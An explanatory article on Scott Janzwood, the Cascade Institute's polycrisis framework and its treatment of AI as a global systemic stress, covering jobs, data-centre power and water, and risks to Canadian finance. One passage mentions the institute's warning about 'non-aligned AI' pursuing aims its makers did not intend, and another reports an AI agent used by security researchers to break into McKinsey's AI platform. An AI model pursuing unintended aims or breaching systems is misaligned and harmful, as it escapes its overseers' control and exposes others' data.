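# Scott Janzwood and the Cascade Institute on artificial intelligence in the global polycrisis

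## Janzwood, the Cascade Institute and the idea of a polycrisis

Scott Janzwood is a scholar of global risk and the Research Director of the Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre that studies how crises in different global systems cause and worsen one another. Its researchers call crises linked in this way a global polycrisis. They count artificial intelligence (AI) among several slow pressures on the world's systems, but their basic ideas come from ecology and complexity science, and their standard examples are pandemics, wars, financial crashes and a warming climate.

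The Cascade Institute's *Media kit* describes the institute as a non-partisan charity affiliated with Royal Roads University that also works on deep geothermal energy and political polarization. Janzwood runs its research programmes and, according to the institute's *Scott Janzwood* page, studies how scientists and policymakers work together on global catastrophic risks, meaning events that could kill a large share of humanity or bring civilization down. He took his doctorate in global governance at the University of Waterloo under Thomas Homer-Dixon, the institute's founder, with a dissertation on how NASA and the United Nations' climate panel handle uncertainty. Before that, according to the Balsillie School's *Scott Janzwood* page, he was a visiting researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a centre known for its work on threats to human survival, including AI. The University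 of Victoria's *Scott Janzwood* page lists his second post, managing projects that speed up innovation in energy systems.

### What counts as a global polycrisis

The word "polycrisis" is older than the institute's use of it. Janzwood and Homer-Dixon write in *What Is a Global Polycrisis?* (2022) that the French thinkers Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern introduced it in a 1999 book, and that Jean-Claude Juncker, then President of the European Commission, later applied it to the European Union's series of troubles. It became widely known only in January 2023, at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos, and most people who picked it up there used it loosely.

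The institute's main attempt to define "polycrisis" is *Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024), a review article on which Janzwood is the third of six authors. It defines a global polycrisis as the "causal entanglement of crises in multiple global systems", serious enough to significantly worsen humanity's prospects. A global system is a worldwide set of connected parts that serves a function in human life, such as food, energy or the economy. The authors count eight such systems and acknowledge that their boundaries are hard to draw.

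The crises in a polycrisis are causally linked. Each changes the course of the others, so that together they do harm that differs from, and usually exceeds, what they would have done separately. If that is right, governments cannot resolve them one at a time. By contrast, a flood and a bank failure in the same month may just be bad luck, which is what politicians usually mean by a "perfect storm".

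Lawrence and colleagues also distinguish a polycrisis from systemic risk, the risk that a whole system fails rather than just one of its parts. Systemic risk concerns possible harm, while a polycrisis consists of crises already under way. Scholars of systemic risk generally trace the risk to one or two systems, but a polycrisis by definition involves more. These scholars also emphasize the complexity of the risks, whereas Lawrence and colleagues emphasize the complexity of the systems that produce them, which are densely connected and can change in ways that are hard to reverse. Only the difference between possible and actual harm is sharp. The number of systems is a matter of degree, and the location of the complexity is largely a matter of emphasis.

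Janzwood's earlier definition was stricter. In the 2022 paper, on which he is first author, he and Homer-Dixon required at least three interacting systemic risks, with the potential for a runaway failure of natural and social systems that would irreversibly and catastrophically damage humanity's prospects. Their own example, however, includes only two systemic risks. In one, a drought leads to food shortages and then to unrest. In the other, rivalry between great powers leads to interference in foreign elections. Together they put authoritarians in power, and the resulting instability makes the food crisis worse.

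The 2024 definition drops the numerical requirement and requires only significant harm, not catastrophic harm. It is much easier to satisfy, and Lawrence and colleagues use it to argue that the world is now in a global polycrisis. They count the oil shocks of the 1970s and the financial crisis of 2008–09 as earlier cases, but grant that some would not call those truly global. They also acknowledge a gap in their argument for the present polycrisis, writing that today's crises are certainly connected, "although exactly how remains unclear".

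### From stress to crisis

The institute explains crises with its stress-trigger-crisis model, which starts with a single system. In normal times feedbacks hold the system within a familiar range, as when a market corrects an overvalued asset. A stress is a slow process that weakens those feedbacks. Lawrence, Shipman and Homer-Dixon (2024), in *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis*, say it lasts years or decades. Some stresses are pressures that build until something gives way, like the grievances behind a revolt. Others are contradictions, as when unregulated markets produce the inequality and pollution that undermine them. Still others are vulnerabilities that a system acquires as it grows more complex.

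A trigger, such as an assassination, a large bankruptcy or a devastating storm, acts over seconds to weeks. Stresses move slowly, so analysts can foresee them to some extent. Triggers are mostly local and the possible ones are very numerous, so their time and place are unpredictable. The model's diagram puts a multiplication sign between stress and trigger because a crisis needs both.

Lawrence and colleagues illustrate this with a ball in a landscape of basins. The ball's position represents the system's present state, and the basin around it represents the range of states in which the system normally stays. Lower ground means greater stability. Ordinary disturbances keep jostling the ball, but it tends to roll back down. Stresses make the basin shallower, so a shock that would once have sent the ball partway up the slope now carries it over the rim.

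The system is unstable while the ball is out of its old basin and has not settled in another. If that instability suddenly harms large numbers of people, it is a crisis. The crisis ends when the ball settles. If it drops back into the same shallow basin, another crisis will probably follow. If it finds a new basin, the system has changed its normal way of working, perhaps for the worse. The authors note that slavery was not a crisis by this definition, because it did immense harm for centuries through its stability.

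Their worked example is the financial crisis of 2008–09. The stresses were the growing worldwide trade in opaque securities backed by overvalued housing, and the increasingly close ties between large financial institutions that owned them. The trigger was the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which started a cascade of defaults. Central banks ended the crisis by rescuing major commercial banks, sharply cutting interest rates and injecting money into national economies. The economy then settled into a new equilibrium of weak demand, low growth and very low interest rates, which lasted a decade or so, until the Covid-19 pandemic.

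The 2008 financial crisis fits the model well, but economists had spent years working out its causes before anyone applied the model to it. The model is more useful for sorting causes than for forecasting. Lawrence, Shipman and Homer-Dixon offer no way to measure how shallow a basin has become before the ball leaves it, and they concede that no analysis of stresses has predicted precisely when and where a system will tip. The line between stress and trigger is also not always sharp, because the last small increment of a stress can be the trigger, as when slightly more warming pushes part of the climate past a threshold.

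### How crises connect

In the model, one crisis becomes a polycrisis through links between systems. Lawrence and colleagues take three broad kinds of link from ecology, where Juan Rocha and colleagues compared thirty types of abrupt ecosystem change in 2018.

A common stress is a slow process that weakens several systems. An ageing population, for example, increases demand for health care and shrinks the workforce while governments have to spend more on welfare. Two systems under the same stress may fail at about the same time even if neither caused the other to fail. A shared trigger can have a similar effect. The authors cite Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which, with the sanctions that followed, set off crises in both energy and food.

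Domino effects run in sequence. The pandemic deepened inequality, an economic stress, and led governments to spend heavily, which triggered inflation. A domino can also be something less than a full crisis. Climate heating, for example, disrupts habitats and brings people into contact with unfamiliar animals, which raises the chance that a virus will jump species and start a pandemic.

Through feedback between systems, an effect can strengthen its own cause. In Lawrence and colleagues' main example, economic turmoil creates grievances that bring populist leaders to power. Those leaders weaken the rule of law, blame foreigners and minorities, and cut ties with the world economy, which deepens the turmoil, for which they again blame enemies. Lawrence and colleagues see this loop in Venezuela, Turkey and Sri Lanka, among other countries. They also extend it to climate change. Nationalist governments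 cooperate less on climate, extreme weather drives migration, and migration feeds nationalism. Some feedbacks dampen a crisis, but they worry most about those that amplify it, because the crisis can then grow faster than institutions can contain it.

They suspect that such feedbacks are synchronizing the world's crises, and compare this to metronomes on a sliding platform. Each metronome nudges the platform, which nudges the others, and soon they all tick together. The platform is easy to identify, but the authors call the corresponding relationships among global crises "opaque and underexplored", so the comparison is best taken as a hypothesis.

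The same caution applies to the diagrams by Lawrence and colleagues. They fault the World Economic Forum's well-known risk maps for showing correlations, drawn from surveys of leaders and experts in business, rather than causes. The arrows in their own diagrams do represent causes, but they base these arrows more on argument and cited cases than on measurement, and they describe the part of one map that covers the future as somewhat speculative. They end by asking for better measures of the key variables.

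### Objections to the concept

The term polycrisis drew criticism as soon as it became fashionable. Gideon Rachman of the *Financial Times* called it a cliché and asked whether it meant anything more than that many bad things are happening and one can affect another. That is close to the 2024 definition, which adds the claim that entangled crises do harm different in size and kind from what the same crises would have done separately. Researchers can at least try to test that claim.

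Others deny that the term describes anything new. The historian Niall Ferguson told the Davos audience that the polycrisis was an "illusion", and the columnist Andreas Kluth objected that the world has seen crises intersect before. In *Earth's polycrisis is no mere illusion*, a 2023 newspaper essay, Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and Janzwood accept that crises converged in the 1970s but argue that the past is no longer a good guide. Their main evidence is the Earth's energy imbalance, which measures how much more heat arrives from space than goes out. They put it at 0.9 watts per square metre, equal to exploding 600,000 Hiroshima-sized bombs in the atmosphere every day. The 2024 paper uses a newer estimate of 1.36 watts, or nearly a million bombs. They also list outbreaks of animal-borne disease since HIV, from SARS in 2002 to Marburg virus, as a sign that such outbreaks are becoming more frequent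 and severe.

The heat figure shows that the climate is in a state no earlier society faced, but not that crises in general have become more entangled. A list of outbreaks alone cannot distinguish more disease from better detection. A stronger case for novelty is that the world's systems have become more connected and more alike. In *Why so much is going wrong at the same time*, Homer-Dixon compares humanity to a field of genetically identical corn, where blight spreads easily from stalk to stalk and harms each one equally. Air freight grew sixfold between 1980 and 2020, and internet use rose from almost nobody to 60 percent of the world's people. World trade in goods grew twelvefold in value between 1980 and 2022, though this is at current prices, so part of the growth is inflation. Banks, crops and software also became more alike across countries. Systems that are both tightly connected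 and uniform are prone to sudden, spreading failure, so there is reason to expect more entanglement even where nobody has yet measured it.

Farwa Sial argues from the left that talk of a polycrisis hides the capitalist interests at the root of the world's troubles. Lawrence and colleagues mostly decline to argue the point, saying that such disputes distract from the shared aim of understanding the crises. But they concede a good deal to her in their own analysis, where they blame neoliberal economic arrangements for making the world economy more connected and more uniform while stripping away social and environmental safeguards. They do not treat capitalism as the single root of the other problems, and a reader who does will find their reply evasive.

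Daniel Drezner, a scholar of international relations, considers the concept neo-Malthusian, meaning that it attributes too much to population growth and scarce resources. The 2024 authors call this a misrepresentation, and their diagrams support them: most of the feedback loops pass through nationalism and hostility to globalization, which are matters of ideology. Drezner's reading is still understandable, because two of the four measures Homer-Dixon uses to show that the present is unlike the past are total energy use and the combined mass of human bodies, though he adds that growth in human body mass is not alarming by itself.

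### Janzwood's share, and his silence on AI

According to a note at the end of the 2024 paper, Lawrence and Homer-Dixon developed the framework and wrote the text, all the co-authors gave input, and Janzwood edited. The stress-trigger-crisis model is therefore not his, though he has a better claim to the stricter definition of 2022. He is also listed last of five authors on Homer-Dixon, Renn and colleagues' *A call for an international research program* (2022), and third of nine on Lawrence, Shipman and colleagues' *Polycrisis Research and Action Roadmap* (2024).

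Web and news searches turn up no article, talk or interview in which Janzwood himself discusses AI. The 2022 paper mentions it once, in a list of "technological stressors" that he and Homer-Dixon quote from a network of charitable funders, and the 2024 paper briefly remarks that AI is transforming the information system. Among his early publications, the closest to the subject is a 2014 article on cyber and information warfare between Russia and Ukraine, written with T. Maurer under the name S. Janz.

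The Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis* page lists work on AI by Janzwood's colleagues. Christopher Collins wrote a study of what AI and data centres mean for Canadian financial institutions, and co-wrote newspaper and magazine pieces on AI with Matt Boulous and Matt Gerken. Edward Parson contributed a thought experiment about an AI that runs a planned economy. *Global Systemic Stresses* (Lawrence, Shipman and Collins, 2025) is the institute's report on long-term stresses, and its acknowledgements list Janzwood and David Mitchell as editors.

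## AI as a long-term stress on global systems

AI was a late addition to the Cascade Institute's account of stresses. The 2024 review article lists five systems undergoing radical change, and one bullet point states that AI is transforming the information system. The article describes the implications for employment, decision making and security as "unclear but likely unprecedented". Its list of current stresses includes inequality, scarce resources, excessive debt, climate heating and ecological damage, but not AI. The guide to polycrisis analysis that Lawrence and colleagues published in April 2024 refers only in passing to "technological advances" as one kind of stress.

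The Cascade Institute made AI a stress in its own right in a preliminary list of twelve stresses on its website. The page is undated, but the numbering of posts on the site suggests that it was published between mid-December 2024 and mid-January 2025. The last entry is the "propagation of large language model artificial intelligence", meaning the spread of systems trained on vast amounts of text, such as those behind chatbots. The institute calls the effects "still nascent", but expects AI to displace both white- and blue-collar workers and to intensify cyberattacks, disinformation and surveillance. It also warns of "non-aligned AI", which pursues aims its makers did not intend, and of "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for inevitable failures in complex, tightly coupled systems.

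In November 2025 Lawrence and colleagues published *Global Systemic Stresses*, which lists fourteen stresses. The last is now the "propagation of artificial intelligence", no longer described as "nascent", and they write that AI is already disrupting all aspects of life.

| List of twelve | List of fourteen | Global systems affected, of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Climate heating | Climate heating | 6 |
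| Biodiversity loss and ecological degradation | Ecological degradation | 4 |
| (none) | Toxicity | 4 |
| Zoonotic viral diseases | Zoonotic disease transfer | 4 |
| Demographic divergence | Demographic divergence | 3 |
| Vulnerability of global food supply | Industrial food production | 5 |
| Energy transition | Changing energy supply | 6 |
| Vulnerability of the global financial system | Financial interconnectedness | 3 |
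| Dysfunctions in the global economy | Economic headwinds | 5 |
| (none) | Economic inequality | 4 |
| Ideological polarization and epistemic fragmentation | Ideological fragmentation and polarization | 6 |
| Expansion of populist authoritarian governance | Political-institutional decay | 4 |
| Great power hegemonic transition | Geopolitical transition | 4 |
| Propagation of large language model AI | Propagation of AI | 6 |

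Both lists run roughly from the environment through the economy to politics, so AI's last place does not mean it is the least important. To choose the fourteen, Lawrence and colleagues surveyed recent risk reports by insurers, consultancies, governments and international bodies, and kept the issues that met their definition of a stress and seemed most threatening. The April 2024 guide describes a weakness of this method, which is that people who answer risk surveys tend to name whatever is in the news. Only four of the World Economic Forum's top ten risks for 2023 were still in its top ten a year later. AI was in the news throughout the period surveyed. The definition is supposed to filter out passing worries, so the case for including AI depends largely on whether it meets that definition.

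### From infrastructure outward

In the 2025 report's scheme, a stress usually starts in one global system and spreads to others. The stress from AI starts in infrastructure, which includes transport and communication channels, buildings and machinery. As operators hand over parts of health care, energy supply and supply chains to AI, they come to depend on software that is opaque, lightly regulated and increasingly autonomous. Lawrence and colleagues add that most experts doubt AI will be able to explain its decisions truthfully and intelligibly by 2028. An operator who cannot find out why a system failed will have trouble repairing it. More automation also gives attackers more targets.

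AI affects world order mainly through competition between states. Governments that fear falling behind have less reason to be cautious, and a sudden breakthrough by one power could lead another to miscalculate. States also compete for the minerals and semiconductors that AI requires. Drones and cyberattacks have already changed warfare, and autonomous weapons would change it further. AI also gives criminals, hackers and terrorists a capacity for large-scale disruption that once belonged mostly to states.

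This last point connects AI to what Lawrence and colleagues call generic stresses, which can weaken any complex system. One is concentration, where a few hubs control so much that a shock to one disables the whole network. Another is the dispersion of power, where small groups become able to disrupt whole societies. AI contributes to both by giving a few companies and states more wealth and control and by letting a lone attacker do more damage. Remedies for the first stress can worsen the second, since breaking up the hubs could put powerful tools in more hands, but Lawrence and colleagues do not explore this conflict.

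Within countries, people use AI to produce more convincing misinformation, which can interfere with elections, inflame social conflicts and reduce trust in institutions. Governments can also use AI for mass surveillance and to control information. These uses mostly worsen two other stresses on the list, polarization and political decay. Social media and authoritarian politics were doing similar harm before generative AI was widely available, so it is hard to say how much of the damage to attribute to AI.

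The authors mention nanotechnology and bioengineering in the opening sentence as "related breakthrough technologies", but later touch on them only when they say terrorists might use AI to make biological weapons. They give neither technology its own mechanism or indicator, so the entry in effect covers only AI.

### Jobs and the forecasts of full automation

AI affects the economy mainly through work. Earlier machines pushed people into more sophisticated tasks. Lawrence and colleagues, citing the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, warn that AI could outdo people at those tasks too. They also expect AI to widen inequality, because some people have better access to it than others and because biased algorithms shut some out. In finance, AI could make markets more opaque and easier to manipulate.

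They rely on Katja Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts for the pace of automation. The experts' combined answers gave a 50 percent chance that by 2047 unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060.

Grace and colleagues also asked when machines could fully take over every occupation, and the 50 percent date for that was 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same world, so the gap of almost seventy years suggests that the wording considerably affected the answers. Lawrence and colleagues quote only the earlier date. They also omit that respondents were told to assume science would continue without major disruption, which is a doubtful assumption in a worsening polycrisis.

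Some forecasters now expect full automation much sooner. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicts in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as a median date for full automation. These are individual judgements and can't replace a new survey, but the 2023 figures are a poor guide to current opinion.

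AI capability has also advanced quickly since the survey, though unevenly across kinds of work. In June 2026, Collins's *AI Infrastructure and Data Centre Risks for Canadian Financial Institutions* quoted a finding that AI's success rates on realistic workplace tasks "remain low". AI was already further along in software. By October, it wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). An AI system can therefore write most of a worker's code without replacing the worker.

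Lawrence and colleagues write that, by the International Labour Organization's 2025 estimate, one person in four has an occupation "presently exposed to displacement". This wording is too strong, because the organization measured whether generative AI could do at least some of an occupation's tasks, and it expects most of the exposed jobs to change rather than disappear. Even a very high exposure figure can be a poor guide to unemployment. Collins cites research from Toronto Metropolitan University in which 98 percent of Canada's roughly 800,000 financial-sector workers are in highly exposed occupations, but this does not mean that nearly all of them will lose their jobs.

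Hiring data provide better evidence. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, as Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from a lack of hiring, not from layoffs, and this would hurt people looking for a first job most. The researchers name AI only as a possible cause, and other factors, such as heavy hiring just after the pandemic, could also explain the shortfall. Still, the pattern fits the idea of a stress better than mass layoffs would, because it builds up over years, is easy to miss, and leaves a growing number of young graduates with a grievance.

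### Electricity and water

AI strains the energy system through the data centres where companies train and run it. Lawrence and colleagues cite a forecast from the consultancy Eurasia Group that the energy demand of the world's data centres will rise 160 percent by 2030, which could more than double their carbon emissions. They do not give a starting year. Collins gives a newer forecast of a 167 percent rise, from 82 gigawatts in 2025 to 219 gigawatts in 2030, with AI responsible for most of the increase.

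The two percentages may not measure quite the same thing, so their apparent agreement may not confirm either forecast. Collins's gigawatts represent the electrical capacity available to servers, not the energy they consume over a year. If the older forecast started from a year before 2025, when demand was lower, the newer one ends considerably higher. Neither figure is for AI alone, since data centres also run ordinary websites and business software.

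Collins equates one gigawatt with the needs of about 750,000 homes, so the forecast increase of 137 gigawatts would be enough for roughly 100 million. The strain is also concentrated in particular places, so a regional grid can run short of power long before the world does. Meta planned to open a one-gigawatt centre in Ohio by the end of 2026 and has announced a five-gigawatt one in Louisiana. In many areas, residents oppose new centres because of the power and water they need.

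Lawrence and colleagues link AI to food through water, which data centres need for cooling. They warn of shortages and higher prices for farmers but give no quantities, and this is the weakest of their six connections. A data centre that competes with farms for the same river can do harm locally, but data centres would strain the global food system only if this happened in many major growing regions at once, and the paper offers no evidence of that.

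### Whether AI fits the definition

Lawrence and colleagues set four conditions for a global systemic stress. It must be a process rather than a single event. It must demonstrably weaken a system's ability to recover from shocks, so that recovery takes longer or costs more. It must operate over years or decades, and it must span several continents or affect most of humanity.

AI easily meets the condition of being a process rather than an event, since it has been spreading through offices, armies and public services since ChatGPT launched in 2022. It is also clearly global, even if access is unequal. It meets the condition on duration more narrowly. Generative AI has been in wide use for only a few years, and the case for treating it as a stress that lasts decades depends on what people expect it to do next.

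The condition on recovery is harder to meet, because most of the authors' evidence concerns harm or possible harm rather than lost resilience. A worker who loses a job to AI is harmed, but the economy is less resilient only if it now recovers from shocks more slowly or at greater cost. Automating critical infrastructure is the most convincing case, because operators who no longer know how to run a system by hand will struggle when the software fails. Even there, the authors cite no measurement of slower or costlier recovery. The condition would also be hard to meet for some of the other stresses, including toxicity, whose long-term effects the authors call relatively unknown.

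AI's speed is also in tension with the reason for studying stresses. Lawrence and colleagues concentrate on stresses because these are easier to foresee than triggers. This reasoning works well for an ageing population, since demographers can already count the people who will retire in twenty years, but it works poorly for AI. Lawrence and colleagues' 2025 profile describes AI's deployment as rapid and its potential as highly uncertain, and in the surveys it cites, the estimated date for full automation shifted by thirteen years in a single year.

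They could reply that their formal definition specifies how long a stress lasts, not how fast it moves. That would keep AI on the list, but stresses would no longer have to be predictable, which was supposed to make them worth tracking. The profile of AI puts several processes under one heading, and it would be better to separate them. The growth of data centres is fairly predictable, because companies announce sites and apply for power years ahead. The spread of AI through workplaces is harder to foresee, though analysts can at least follow it as it happens. A sudden leap in capability, such as the military breakthrough they worry about, looks more like a trigger. Their model already allows a stress to produce triggers in its own system or in another.

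### Breadth and severity

The authors count six of the nine global systems as affected by AI. Only climate heating, changing energy supply and ideological fragmentation affect as many. They leave out ecology, health and climate, but their own text gives grounds for adding health and climate. It mentions automated health care and bioterrorists equipped with AI, which bear on health, and the rising carbon emissions of data centres, which bear on climate.

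Lawrence and colleagues might answer that the emissions reach the climate through the energy system, where they have already counted AI's effect. But they list climate among the systems that industrial food production affects, even though much of that effect also passes through the energy system, in the fuel that farms and transport burn. With health and climate added, AI would affect eight systems, more than any other stress on the list. An equally generous reading might raise some of the other totals too. The ranking depends heavily on how far the authors follow each chain of effects.

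Even a perfect count would not show how serious a stress is, because the totals measure breadth "but not severity", as the authors acknowledge. AI's tie with climate heating therefore does not mean that the two are equally dangerous. Financial interconnectedness shares the lowest total, three, although it was one of the stresses behind the 2008–09 financial crisis.

Analysts would need to track each stress over time to judge its severity, and the authors suggest data for this. For climate heating, temperature records show that warming has sped up from 0.18°C to 0.27°C per decade. For AI, they recommend databases of incidents and cyberattacks, and an index that grades seven companies on safety. Reported incidents could rise because AI is weakening the systems that rely on it, but also because more people are using AI or because reporting has improved. Figures on how long hospitals, grids and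 banks take to recover when their AI fails would come much closer to what the definition requires.

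## AI as a link between crises, and technology as a response

A bank, a hospital and a power company can all depend on the same data centre. AI could therefore link global systems as well as slowly weaken individual ones. A failure in one system could then spread to others, or several could fail together.

The Cascade Institute's framework has three terms for how global crises worsen. Amplification means that crises become larger, acceleration that they become more frequent, and synchronization that they happen together. The institute pictures the first two as a wave, in which the height of a peak represents the size of a disturbance and the distance between peaks represents the time between disturbances. A peak counts as a crisis only if it rises above a line that society sets by judging how much harm is too much.

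In practice, amplification and acceleration are hard to tell apart. If disturbances grow larger without coming more often, more of them become large enough to count as crises, so crises become more frequent. A rising number of serious outages could mean that failures are more common, or that each one now does more damage.

Synchronization is a looser term. It can mean that events fall into a shared rhythm, that the parts of a system all act alike (as when investors dump the same shares), or just that crises follow one another quickly. AI seems most likely to contribute by making many people and firms act alike.

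### How AI could worsen crises

Lawrence and colleagues list five generic stresses, and in their 2025 profile of AI they touch on dense connection, concentration and the spread of disruptive power to small groups. The profile does not mention uniformity, but their general account of it applies easily to AI. If many banks bought the same model to trade shares, they could all make the same mistake on the same day. Their failures would be synchronized, and they would be larger because no bank with a different model would be there to buy what the others were selling.

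Collins gives some evidence of this in his study of Canadian financial institutions. He cites research in which AI-generated content interacted with automated trading systems and moved individual share prices by 3 to 7 percent before anyone could check the content. In 2023, a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon made the stock market dip. The dip was brief, which suggests that the market's ordinary feedbacks still worked.

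Dense connection helps a system learn and innovate until its parts can't handle the volume and speed of what reaches them. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, could push systems past that point. Collins warns that agents can pass on errors and interact with other automated systems in ways nobody planned.

Networks that are robust on their own can also cause each other to fail. Lawrence and colleagues cite the blackout that spread across Italy in September 2003, when failing power stations disabled parts of the communication network that other stations relied on. The same could happen if grid operators came to rely on AI running in data centres, because the data centres rely on the grid.

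The spread of disruptive power mainly affects acceleration, because crises have more possible triggers when more people can start them. In February 2026, as Collins recounts, security researchers used an AI agent to break into the internal AI platform of the consultancy McKinsey, and the agent reached 46.5 million chat messages and almost 750,000 files. In April, the AI company Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found thousands of vulnerabilities across every major operating system. The US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an urgent meeting about it.

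Neither case was a crisis. The people who found the weaknesses were not trying to exploit them, and such discoveries give owners a chance to fix them. Anthropic also said it would delay Mythos's public release because it considered the model too powerful to offer without restrictions. AI will make crises more frequent only if attackers gain more from it than defenders do. Collins quotes a security executive who thinks attackers have the advantage "for now".

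The remaining generic stress is growth that creates demands faster than the means to meet them. In some Canadian provinces, for example, data centre developers have asked for more electricity than the rest of the province needs, though they may not build everything they have asked to connect.

### A study of Canadian finance

Collins wrote his June 2026 study for the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian body that works on risk in finance. He sorts the risks into three layers. Operational risks come from relying on AI and on the buildings, power and water behind it. Investment risks come from owning or lending to companies whose value depends on AI's growth. Downstream risks reach financial institutions through AI's effects on the economy, politics and relations between states. He considers downstream risks the hardest to anticipate and the ones institutions are least ready for.

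Concentration is high in the first two layers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two-thirds of the world market for cloud infrastructure, the rented computing on which most AI runs. A long outage at one of them could disrupt several large Canadian institutions at once, and staff could not easily take over some of the work by hand. In the stock market, seven American technology companies make up more than 30 percent of the value of the S&P 500, a concentration last seen in the late 1990s.

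These two figures partly cover the same companies, since all three cloud providers, counting Google's parent Alphabet, are among the seven. A bank could therefore run its software on Microsoft's cloud, own Microsoft shares through an index fund, and lend money to the developer of a data centre that Microsoft plans to rent. A single piece of bad news could affect all three, even though a risk manager would list them as separate exposures.

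Debt adds to the danger. Collins cites estimates that companies could spend three to five trillion US dollars on AI infrastructure in the coming years, much of it borrowed. He also acknowledges that AI companies have real customers and growing revenue, so today's prices may prove justified. But investors in railways and the internet suffered crashes along the way, even though both technologies eventually transformed economies.

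The study contains one actual case of an attack on data centres disrupting finance. In early March 2026, Iran attacked data centres in the United Arab Emirates with drones, disrupting banks, payment services and business software in the region. Collins quotes a report that calls it the first direct military attack on big technology companies' data centres. In the institute's terms, a crisis in world order triggered trouble in infrastructure and finance. But banks used data centres for payments long before generative AI, so the episode is better evidence of the danger of relying on data centres than of any danger specific to AI. Collins does not say how long the disruptions lasted or what they cost.

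### From a drought to a market correction

Collins uses a six-step scenario to show how the layers interact. He does not sort the steps into stresses, triggers and crises, but they fit the institute's model roughly as follows.

| Step | Event | Place in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A severe drought hits a major data-centre region, cutting cooling water while air conditioning strains the grid | Stress, with a trigger when water or power runs short |
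| 2 | Data centres cut back operations, and doubts grow about the cloud's reliability | Crisis in infrastructure, if the harm is wide enough |
| 3 | Financial services that depend on AI deteriorate | Crisis spreading to finance, on the same condition |
| 4 | Political opposition grows, and governments limit water use and tighten reviews of new projects | Stress on the industry, with emergency limits as a further trigger |
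| 5 | Investors lower their expectations for data centres, and share prices in the sector fall | Trigger for the wider market |
| 6 | Losses spread through index funds and related holdings | Financial crisis, if the losses are large enough |

Although the drought comes first in this story, it is better classed as a stress than a trigger, because triggers act within weeks and droughts can last for years. Lawrence and colleagues use droughts lasting several seasons as an example of a stress, with a lightning strike as the trigger that starts the wildfire. The trigger here is better placed at the moment when cooling water runs out or a heatwave overloads the grid.

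The Cascade Institute's *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis Guide* (2024) says analysts can draw such a scenario as a domino diagram, which follows a timeline, or as a feedback diagram, which shows the loops. Collins's scenario is a domino diagram in prose. It branches at the drought, which leads separately to the technical failures in steps 2 and 3 and to the political reaction in step 4. The branches meet when investors react to both.

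The sequence could most clearly loop back from step 4 to step 2, because emergency limits on water would force data centres to cut back further. This would become a full loop only if the resulting outages strengthened the opposition, and they might not, since angry bank customers might demand that data centres get more water. A stronger loop could form after step 5. Falling valuations would make it harder to borrow for new data centres, which would slow building, lower growth forecasts and reduce valuations again.

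The causal chain from the drought to the first failures runs in one direction, because a fall in share prices does not end a dry season. In the longer run, the fall might ease the original stress, because a poorer industry would build fewer data centres and use less water. This dampening feedback would come too late to help anyone caught in the crash.

### When the starting point is job losses

Collins briefly describes a second case, in which AI displaces workers on a large scale, making consumer loans riskier and feeding populist movements that demand limits on AI. The job losses are a common stress on the financial and political systems. This case needs no trigger such as a drought or drone strike, and it could develop for years before anyone called it a crisis.

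AI-driven job loss also feeds back on itself more readily than the drought does. It creates demand for limits on AI, and those limits would slow further losses. Taxes could work in a similar way. In a magazine piece, Collins and Matt Gerken argue that governments will tax big technology companies more heavily to support displaced workers, and that support would help people keep up their loan payments. But the institute's framework also describes a reinforcing loop in which populist leaders damage the economy and then benefit from the anger this causes. Which loop is stronger would depend on what the populists did in office. Restricting AI might ease the problem, but it might not if they also started a trade war.

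The evidence so far supports only the first step of this argument. Collins finds no significant link between exposure to AI and employment across the whole economy, but he cites a Stanford study in which employment fell by a relative 16 percent among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. In February 2026 Citrini Research predicted mass white-collar layoffs followed by defaults on mortgages and private loans, but other researchers objected that AI is unlikely to cause job losses on that scale.

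### How strong the evidence is

Collins claims only that the drought scenario is plausible. He gives no probability for any step and does not estimate how strongly one step would cause the next. The scenario requires every step to happen. If, for illustration, each of the five later steps had an even chance of happening once the earlier ones had happened, the whole sequence would follow only one such drought in thirty-two. But a market correction could also start with poor earnings or a blockade of Taiwan, where one company made 70 percent of the world's semiconductors in 2025. The scenario's ending is therefore more likely than this particular route to it.

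Some links have better support than others. According to an analysis Collins cites, about a quarter of existing data centres and nearly a third of those under construction are in regions where water will probably become scarcer by 2050. Even without a drought, political opposition blocked or stalled 48 projects worth at least 156 billion dollars in 2025. The step from local cutbacks to failing bank services is weaker, because the scenario leaves out the possibility that a cloud provider with spare capacity elsewhere could move some of the work. The step from a regional shortage to losses across the market is weaker still. Collins reports no market correction after the strikes in the Emirates, although they did disrupt banks.

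The framework acknowledged in 2024 that such links needed better evidence, and called for valid and reliable measures of the variables involved. Poor data is one obstacle. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Preparing for a future of interconnected shocks*, most databases of shocks classify times and places inconsistently, miss some events, and have gaps in their estimates of harm, especially for low-income countries. *A systemic risk assessment methodological framework for the global polycrisis* notes that AI ranks highly in risk surveys, but surveys measure how worried people are and can't show how strongly AI links one crisis to another.

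The institute is developing its own tool, the *Polycrisis Core Model*, which uses cross-impact balance analysis to explore possible states of the world in 2040. In this method, experts usually score how strongly each possible state of one system favours or hinders each possible state of another, often on a scale from −3 to +3. A scenario is consistent if every system is in the state that the others, taken together, favour most. For example, if a stagnant economy and a polarized public together gave authoritarian government a score of 4 and liberal democracy a score of −2, a scenario that combined stagnation and polarization with liberal democracy would be inconsistent, and the analysts would discard it.

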